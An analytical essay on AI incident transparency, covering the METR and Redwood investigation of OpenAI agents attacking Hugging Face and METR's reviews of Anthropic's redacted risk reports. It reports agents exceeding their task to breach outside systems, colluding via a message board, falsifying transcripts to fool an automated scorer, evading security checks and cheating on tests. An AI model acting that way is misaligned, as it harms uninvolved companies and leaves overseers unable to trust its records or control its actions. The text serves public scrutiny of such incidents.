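Other numbers are harder to reconcile. The categories for messages other than files add up to 70,677, but elsewhere METR gives about 63,000 such messages, possibly because it counted them differently. The discrepancy hardly affects the headline figure, since adding the files and the probable messages among the unclassified entries brings even the lower count to about 70,000. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from the third visit, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attacking agents. Both percentages can be right,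 because many agents on the board never joined the attack, but only someone with the transcripts could confirm that they are.

The most important claim is that the final set of transcripts was nearly complete, because the earlier set was far from complete. To test this, the investigators again drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. METR reports that the agent found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, found only the author or a script the author had written in six, and could not trace the remaining message.

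The rows of the table add up to 101 because the middle group has seven messages instead of the text's six. The investigators may have counted one message twice. According to the figures in the text, the agents in the dataset wrote 99% of the sampled messages, and the transcripts show 93% of the sampled messages being written. The investigators conclude from this that their agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

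A sample of 100 can mislead by chance, and a confidence interval shows by how much. The simplest formula is unsuitable for a result this close to 100%. For 99 messages out of 100 it gives a range of 97% to 101%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of messages, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *n* = 100, the interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8% for *p̂* = 0.99 and from 86.3% to 96.6% for *p̂* = 0.93. The first result is consistent with the claim of "well over 95%" but doesn't quite prove it, because the true share could be slightly below 95%. The claim of a bit over 90% falls well within the second interval. One message more or less would move these limits by only a percentage point or two, so the mistake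 in the table barely affects the results. Even the lowest limit, 86.3%, is far better than the 30% that OpenAI calculated for the earlier set.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the AI agent that did the tracing. The test also misses agents that only read the board, because they left no messages to sample, although the text search should have caught them. It covers only one board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, including outside OpenAI's systems. The investigators think these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but they based that estimate on scans of the same transcripts.

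Evidence from outside OpenAI supports at least one fact. The transcripts suggest that the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, and Hugging Face reports, based on its own records, that it cut them off that day.

### Why excerpts cannot show frequency

The thirty raw excerpts are vivid, and news reports used them heavily. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes an agent that had concluded "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The excerpt shows that at least one agent thought like this, but a reader could easily conclude that most did.

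Because the investigator selects the excerpts, they do not by themselves show how common a behavior was. An investigator could find thirty good examples of an agent doubting the ethics of the attack whether 40 or 900 of the 1,300 transcripts contained such doubts, and the published excerpts might look the same in either case. Adding more excerpts would not help unless the reader also knew how many transcripts the investigator had searched and how many contained no such doubts.

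The report also includes a random sample of the same size, which is far more informative. The investigators drew thirty agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Wilson's formula gives a range of 17% to 48% for all the agents in the dataset. That range is wide, but it rules out both that this coordinator directed nearly all the agents and that it hardly mattered.

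The report quotes or paraphrases three agents that considered alerting a human. The investigators also searched all the transcripts and found only three to six real examples of this, which is under half of one percent, and none of those agents alerted one. Without that count, the excerpts might have led readers to suppose that a fair number of agents considered whistleblowing.

Most of the report's claims about frequency come from searches like that one. The investigators gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of a behaviour and had it search every transcript for examples. They ran twelve of these sweeps on the full dataset. The results depend heavily on the description. A strict sweep found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Neither number is wrong, but whether tampering counts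 as a minority interest depends on which criteria are used. An outsider with the transcripts could read a few dozen borderline cases and decide which definition was more sensible.

### AI analysts and altered records

Nobody could have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days. They often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 100 hours.

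The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three researchers could absorb. For three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on agents evading security checks, the researchers did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

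The agents' analysis was often poor. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the agents' outputs were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

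The AI analysts' mistakes also tended in one direction. Wijk told The New York Times that the main problem was that the AI was "very credulous" and tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators warn that their report may present the agents' motives too charitably for this reason, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

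GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that their AI analysts were lying to protect other agents, but they could not rule it out and doubted that they would have noticed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the investigation as a real-world test of whether people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI, and concluded that it "came up short". That seems too harsh a verdict on this report. The investigators wrote that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had that much time, and without AI the public would have learned much less. Still, the case for having other people examine the transcripts is stronger than usual, because for many claims no human has yet read the supporting passage.

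The records were not entirely reliable, because agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts so that the record of an action did not match what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. However, the search missed some instances that the researchers knew about from other work, and more skilful tampering would be harder to find. The investigators reasonably doubt that much of it exists, because if agents had progressed from crude tests to flawless forgery, the search should have found some intermediate attempts, and it found none.

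The copy of the message board may also be altered or incomplete. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained enough control over the underlying system to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents did so in any way that mattered, partly because they had little reason to. The investigators also had no evidence of deletions or edits by OpenAI. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing that contradicted this.

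### The dispute over independence

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was among the sharpest critics of the investigation's scope. He told The New York Times that it had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought that the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Platformer made much the same complaint. The investigators' report lists what they had to leave out. OpenAI's explanation for ending the period on 13 July is reasonable for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but it does not explain why OpenAI kept the following week's events out of the investigation.

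Other critics object to OpenAI's control over the terms. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Mother Jones, writing in November about OpenAI's later agreements with outside assessors, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what it covers. The publishers of Mother Jones and The New York Times have sued OpenAI, but the facts the two publications cite about the terms come largely from the investigators' own report.

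The investigation's record on access, disclosure and independence was mixed. The investigators' access was poor at first and good by the end, though its scope was narrow. OpenAI controlled disclosure almost completely. The investigators wrote their own conclusions, so they were more independent than the redaction terms would suggest, but they rewrote parts of the report after comments from a company whose cooperation they would need again.

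The investigators explain in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Few investigators would admit in print that concern for future access affected their judgements, and the admission makes the rest of the report more credible. It also weakens their statement about redactions, because that statement depends on their judgement of which removals were important, and judgements about redaction were among those affected. They do not identify the decisions involved, so a reader cannot tell whether they softened an adjective or stopped contesting the deletion of a paragraph. Even so, the published findings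 were unflattering to OpenAI. The public learned that about 700 of the company's agents had joined an attack on another company, that many knew they were exceeding their task, and that none had alerted a human.

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling The New York Times that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publishing their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and promised that OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations. The investigators also called it an excellent precedent, and praised the staff who had found time for them in a very busy period.

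No rule required OpenAI to do any of this, as Platformer acknowledged. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, regards that as the real problem, and complained to The New York Times that AI companies face "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". His complaint has some merit, because OpenAI could have ended the investigation after the second of the three visits, and the researchers would then have published their report without knowing that agents had altered the transcripts.

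## Hugging Face's request for the agents' traces

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the traces (transcripts) of the "rogue" agents that had entered his company's systems. He was asking for much more than the excerpts that METR and Redwood were later able to print. According to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026), he made the request on X and also asked for $100 million worth of computing power.

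Delangue wanted the computing power for cyber defence work across Hugging Face's community. Ticong quotes no specific reason for wanting the traces, only a general appeal for "radical transparency". She herself suggests that researchers could use them to reconstruct the events without relying on OpenAI's account, and to look for moments when someone could have intervened.

Others had asked for more detail a few days earlier, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now chief scientist at the AI startup Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. He asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or its values had drifted from its subagents' values, and how it had justified its behaviour. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wanted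 "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the outside investigation days later, posted thirteen points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. Penligent, a security company, listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not disclosed. Of all these, only Delangue and Schulman seem to have asked for the raw record.

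OpenAI replied to the general criticism by promising a technical report. When Ticong wrote on 27 July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release the traces or provide the computing power. It published the report on 26 August, along with a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they answer most of Penligent's questions, but they contain no complete transcript or offer to release one. OpenAI promised only to keep sharing what it learns. It is unclear whether the company has since answered Delangue or released any traces.

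### Three accounts of the attack

| | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 27 July | 26 August | 26 August |
| Main evidence | Its platform logs, and agents' logs from an outside code sandbox | OpenAI's logs, transcripts and training records | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | April to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
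| Raw evidence shown | Commands and code | One short message | Thirty excerpts of reasoning, plus messages |

Hugging Face's timeline gives times to the minute and reproduces commands word for word, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions by matching its own logs with the agents' logs from a code sandbox, a separate computing environment they had used outside Hugging Face. The agents had encrypted many of their files, and Hugging Face decoded most of them with an openly available AI model.

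The reconstruction refers to "the agent", although hundreds of agents had taken part. Hugging Face could see in detail what the attacker did, but had to infer its intentions from its behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's technical report covers events that Hugging Face could not see. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and using an internal system as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. That decision was outside METR and Redwood's remit.

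The report was less informative about the agents' thinking. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini called it notably less technical than Hugging Face's timeline and noted that it omitted the agents' prompt and the messages OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Other critics complained that it had almost no verbatim reasoning. They were right about the report, which quotes one short message from May, gives a "hypothetical example" of another, and prints none of the agents' chains of thought.

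OpenAI's blog post has more, with about fifteen passages of reasoning and seven messages, and these partly answer Schulman's questions. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This shows how one agent justified its actions, but OpenAI chose the excerpt, and readers cannot see the rest of the transcript.

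The post also quotes agents that refused to join the attack, but does not give their number. METR reported that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly.

### Where the accounts disagree

The most important disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's blog post is closer to METR's view than to the technical report. It describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because they were worried about the scorer.

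The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified tool calls in some of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and guessed that a scoring model would have read transcripts like these. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs, but neither report establishes that they do. This matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

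ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its 898 tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved as intended. OpenAI reports only 198 tasks for which its models had never produced a correct answer. Either the creators' estimate is too high or OpenAI's models had passed at least 70 impossible tasks by some unintended method. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. Transcripts of the earlier tests could show whether OpenAI's models had been cheating before July without anyone noticing.

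The agents' traces would not settle disagreements about things other than the agents' behavior. For example, OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early warning signs "could" have triggered an earlier response, but uses "should" in its blog post. Judging which word is fairer would require staff messages and records of decisions, which Delangue does not appear to have requested.

### The case for full release

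Outside researchers have already shown that they will use raw evidence if they can get it. The agents had left files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and the security company HiddenLayer published a study of them, *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), on 31 July. A technical companion, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, draws on more than 500 of these files. The files alone were good evidence of what the agents had done but poor evidence of why. HiddenLayer thought the agents' apparent goal was to obtain the solution to the test, but METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, later disputed this.

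Releasing the traces would also let others look for mistakes, including any made by METR's AI analysts. OpenAI also used automated tools to study millions of records from its models' training and testing. Its report includes graphs in which cheating and unauthorised communication become more common or more serious during training. Those graphs depend on how the tools classified each record, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the classifications were reasonable without seeing a sample of the records.

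Publishing technical evidence can help defenders too. Hugging Face released its details "because the technique matters more than the incident" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). Elastic, which sells security software, used the timeline to work out how to detect similar attacks. The traces could add the agents' failed attempts and their preparations before reaching Hugging Face.

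However, the most urgent defensive use of the traces, identifying the attacker, does not require publication. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose system it was. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The companies identified the attacker by comparing these records privately. A victim needs such help within hours, and a public archive would take much longer to prepare.

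Having more people read the full transcripts would not guarantee a better analysis. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Hugging Face's responders had to sort through more than 17,000 events mixed with agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software. Some readers would misread the transcripts, and a striking quotation would probably spread faster than its correction. But if the transcripts were public, anyone could challenge a mistaken reanalysis, whereas only OpenAI can now check most of METR's claims.

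### Attack methods and credentials

The transcripts contain working methods for breaking into computer systems. Delaying publication removes much of the danger from flaws that a software maker can fix. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited in Artifactory, the software they had turned into a message board. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that by 28 July the release notes for a new version listed eight security flaws and credited OpenAI with reporting them. Organisations would remain vulnerable until they installed the update, but a delay of several months would give most of them time to install it. Hugging Face had also published many of the commands used against it, so withholding those commands now would achieve little.

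Delay is less useful against someone who wants to build a hacking agent. OpenAI expects attackers to "refine and distill" groups of agents like the ones in this incident. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and more than a thousand long records of agents reasoning through an attack could be valuable training material even after every flaw has been fixed. OpenAI could remove the commands and publish the reasoning, but then researchers couldn't check whether an agent did what it claimed. Controlled access is a better solution, provided that the approved researchers can keep the transcripts secure. The agents' success at getting into other people's systems is a reason for strict security.

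Passwords and access keys are an easier problem, because publishing a credential does little harm once its owner has replaced it. OpenAI would have to confirm the replacement with every affected owner, including people who had accidentally exposed their credentials online before the agents found them. Redaction alone would be risky, since the agents sometimes encrypted data or split it into pieces, and an automated search could miss some passwords. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran its analysis of the attack within its own systems so that no credentials would leave them.

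### Uninvolved third parties

The attack affected companies that had no part in OpenAI's test. By 28 July OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report names one cloud provider, Modal, and quotes it as saying that the agents had not compromised its platform. The report identifies another company only as "Organization 1". The agents had used the account of one of that company's customers to store files, and OpenAI found no evidence of wider harm to the company.

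Replacing a company's name in a 37-page report is easy, but in a transcript of several million words, the company might also be identifiable from a web address, an account name or an error message. Agents also copied private data, including four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and parts of private datasets on its platform. Delaying publication would not make that data less private. Delangue can agree to the release of his own company's information, but he cannot consent for every customer whose data the agents read.

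OpenAI could avoid much of this problem by releasing only part of the transcripts. Many agents spent long periods on the message board trying to fool the scorer before the attack on Hugging Face began, and transcripts that end before then should contain much less of other people's data. Researchers could also use them to study why the agents cooperated. Those who want to examine the attack itself could apply for controlled access, and the affected companies would decide whether to allow it.

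### Transcripts as training data

AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so future models could be trained on public transcripts and might learn from them how to deceive a scorer or recruit other agents. OpenAI does not give this as a reason for withholding the transcripts in either of its August publications, but it plans to filter its artificial training data more carefully for material that could reinforce misaligned behaviour. METR was similarly concerned that reading the transcripts for its analysis might have made GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to collude with the agents it was studying.

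There is better evidence that models can misuse published material without being trained on it. Once the agents had internet access, some read the ExploitGym paper and its public code. They used the code to work out the flags, and the paper led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flags. An agent taking a similar test later could search a public archive of transcripts for tricks that had worked and mistakes to avoid.

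A delay would not help, because next year's models could learn from the transcripts just as easily. Publishers can add a distinctive string of characters to a dataset so that AI companies can find it and exclude it from training, but this works only if the companies cooperate and nobody reposts the text without the string. Controlled access to the transcripts would be more reliable. The benefit might be modest, though, because METR's 91-page report, OpenAI's blog post and hundreds of news articles already describe the same behaviour. The transcripts would mainly add step-by-step examples, and nobody seems to have measured how much those would affect a model.

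OpenAI also has legal and financial reasons to be cautious, as any company in trouble would. Fortune noted that the law is unclear on whether agents count as an extension of the company that runs them. It also wrote that OpenAI was preparing to go public, and that its handling of the incident would probably affect the initial share price. Controlled access would do little to ease those worries, because a researcher who found something damaging in the transcripts would presumably want to publish it.

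## Reviewers who read the unredacted text and report on what was removed

A company that wants to keep part of a report secret can let an outsider read the whole text and tell the public whether the redactions are fair. Suppose Larch writes its own account of the deleted appointments and blacks out a paragraph to protect "trade secrets". Readers cannot know whether the paragraph describes a training method or admits that Larch ignored a complaint, but a reviewer who has read it can say which without revealing the method.

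Anthropic has asked METR for this kind of public statement, or attestation, since 2025. The documents under review were Anthropic's assessments of how dangerous its own models might be. They were not accounts of incidents, but they drew on similar records, such as test data, training details and staff interviews. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose publication would not benefit the public enough to justify it. It promised to ask every internal and external reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate.

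### The first review, October 2025

In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR the complete draft of its assessment, with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also saw sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team.

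METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the published reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

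The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of internal research. METR found them justified on balance because the details would plausibly help competitors and would add little to safety or transparency. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Without that confirmation, readers could not have ruled out unmarked deletions.

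Only a few redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. They concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the removed text. In the final report, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR some details of the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1 and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which is the computing power that an unchanged training method would have needed to reach the same performance. The estimate stayed secret, which METR thought appropriate. METR vouched that the estimate existed and supported the argument but could not directly verify it, so readers had to rely on Anthropic for its accuracy.

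METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. It agreed, based on the evidence and reasoning in the report, that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, but extended that judgement to Opus 4.1 "based on redacted information shared with us". A reader who does not want to rely on METR can therefore accept only the first judgement.

The most valuable part of the review was METR's follow-up on a checklist, which had little to do with the redactions. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found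 evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic later published information on the subject alongside another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR also got permission to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, though one interview is weak evidence that the whole list is accurate.

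### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Readers saw only the published list, so they could not tell which weaknesses Anthropic had fixed after METR pointed them out. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR published two reviews, one of the version it received on 11 February 2026 and one of a revision it received on 3 March. In the accompanying post, METR (2026) recommended reading the first review.

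Anthropic made five redactions to its sabotage risk report, with the reason for each in a footnote. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that disclosing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic in some way without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But METR questioned two of the labels. Anthropic had labelled four redactions "intellectual property protection", although one of those passages contained only commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It had labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

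METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February. Anthropic's revision a week later led METR to withdraw two significant criticisms and six minor ones. But METR repeated its comments on the redactions word for word in the second review, so Anthropic does not seem to have acted on them by then. The objections were mild, and Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the passages alone. But the attestation gave METR no power to restore redacted text, and because it did not identify the passage that Anthropic could partly publish, readers could not easily press the company about it.

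Much of the non-public evidence was in private correspondence, in which Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, rather than in the redacted passages. When an answer settled a criticism, METR left the criticism in the review and labelled it "issue resolved by private correspondence". The first review has three of these labels. In one case, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained why Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to AI safety research than earlier models had. Anthropic then gave METR an explanation, and METR marked the objection as resolved. Readers know only that the explanation satisfied METR.

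Other answers became public. Anthropic had written that it lacked confidence in one test result but had not published the score. It privately confirmed to METR that the score was low, and METR published that fact. Anthropic then added enough information to its revised report for METR to remove the point.

Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. These problems meant that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who saw only the published score would have had no reason to draw either conclusion.

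### A missing answer in a staff survey

In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five did not at first choose "unlikely", the answer for a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and then published the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

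According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR's post about the review (2026) calls this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and prepared an updated review without the criticism, but it also published the original, so the mistake stayed on record.

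METR was also able to publish some of the questionnaire's wording. The table with the most important question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might encourage employees to understate what the model could do. Because the wording is public, readers can decide whether the question was leading rather than rely on METR's judgment.

The section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It had made a similar exception in March for facts it learned in correspondence. This is a serious gap in the method, because a company can avoid a reviewer's judgment by leaving sensitive facts out of the draft instead of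 redacting them. A reviewer of an incident report would need to judge what the company left out as well as what it redacted.

METR concluded that Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The second reason is useful to a sceptical reader because it does not depend on anything Anthropic showed METR in private.

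### The Frontier Risk Report

METR wrote its own text for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 instead of commenting on a company's. The report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents. Each company first received its private report and chose which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then published the public report, and says in Backlist that the companies had no editorial control over it. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the assessment and negotiating the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

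The order of the steps helps the reviewer. METR wrote out its full argument before it knew which facts it would have to leave out, and each company knew what METR would say if the company approved everything. If a company refused permission for a fact, the private report still recorded what METR had thought with that fact included. But the public cannot read the private reports, so only METR and the company concerned can see how much leaving facts out weakened an argument.

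In a June progress report, METR (2026) said its incidents came from public documents, such as the system cards that companies release with new models, from private reports by companies, and from its own tests, where it had seen models cheat. It rated the incidents on how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and on what the agent had done to avoid detection. Readers can use the ratings to compare incidents without seeing the transcripts, but they have little to check a rating against unless the incident is already public.

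METR named the four companies that took part, but that does not show which company each incident came from. Anyone can trace an incident from a system card to the company that published the card. An incident that a company reported in confidence presumably counts as non-public evidence, in which case METR could identify the company only with that company's approval. The total of 44 incidents depends partly on how much the companies chose to report, so it does not measure how often agents misbehave, and ranking companies by number of incidents would penalise the most candid one.

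### When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

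Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its report did not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch, 2026) contains a German translation of METR's summary of the redactions, which gives the terms in more detail. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on what was removed. The redaction statement in the Hugging Face report had made similar disclosures. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the table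 and other notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted material.

Some of METR's figures show how much difference the private data made. Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR calculated 1.9 using Anthropic's own index of test results. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains the published figure, so on this measure the private data raised the estimate without contradicting it. Outsiders could check part of the calculation if Anthropic released those models.

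Readers have no comparable way to check METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and said its understanding of such limits had changed several times during the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these limits. Readers therefore lack the reasoning that would help them decide how much weight to give the forecast.

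Attestation works much less well here than it did in 2025. Most competent reviewers would probably agree on whether a blacked-out paragraph contains intellectual property, because the question is fairly narrow. But in November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. When experts who have seen the evidence are that uncertain, one reviewer's reading is a poor substitute for letting others analyse it.

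METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is probably the best example of what an attestation can add, because nobody could have reached that conclusion from the public report alone. But the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so readers learned that the report understated it, but less clearly by how much.

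Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions would make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He thought the decision was right but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

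His safety argument is plausible, since a method that speeds up one company's research could well speed up another's. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because secrecy protects its lead over competitors and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and the safety argument would justify withholding almost any evidence about why a company's research was going well.

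### Control over the reviewer's text

A reviewer bound by confidentiality needs the company's permission to publish, even when the review is about the company's redactions. The table shows how much control Anthropic had over METR's text in each case.

| Review | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
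| March 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information, and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about changes in training |
| May 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information, and a veto over publication | No changes |
| November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |

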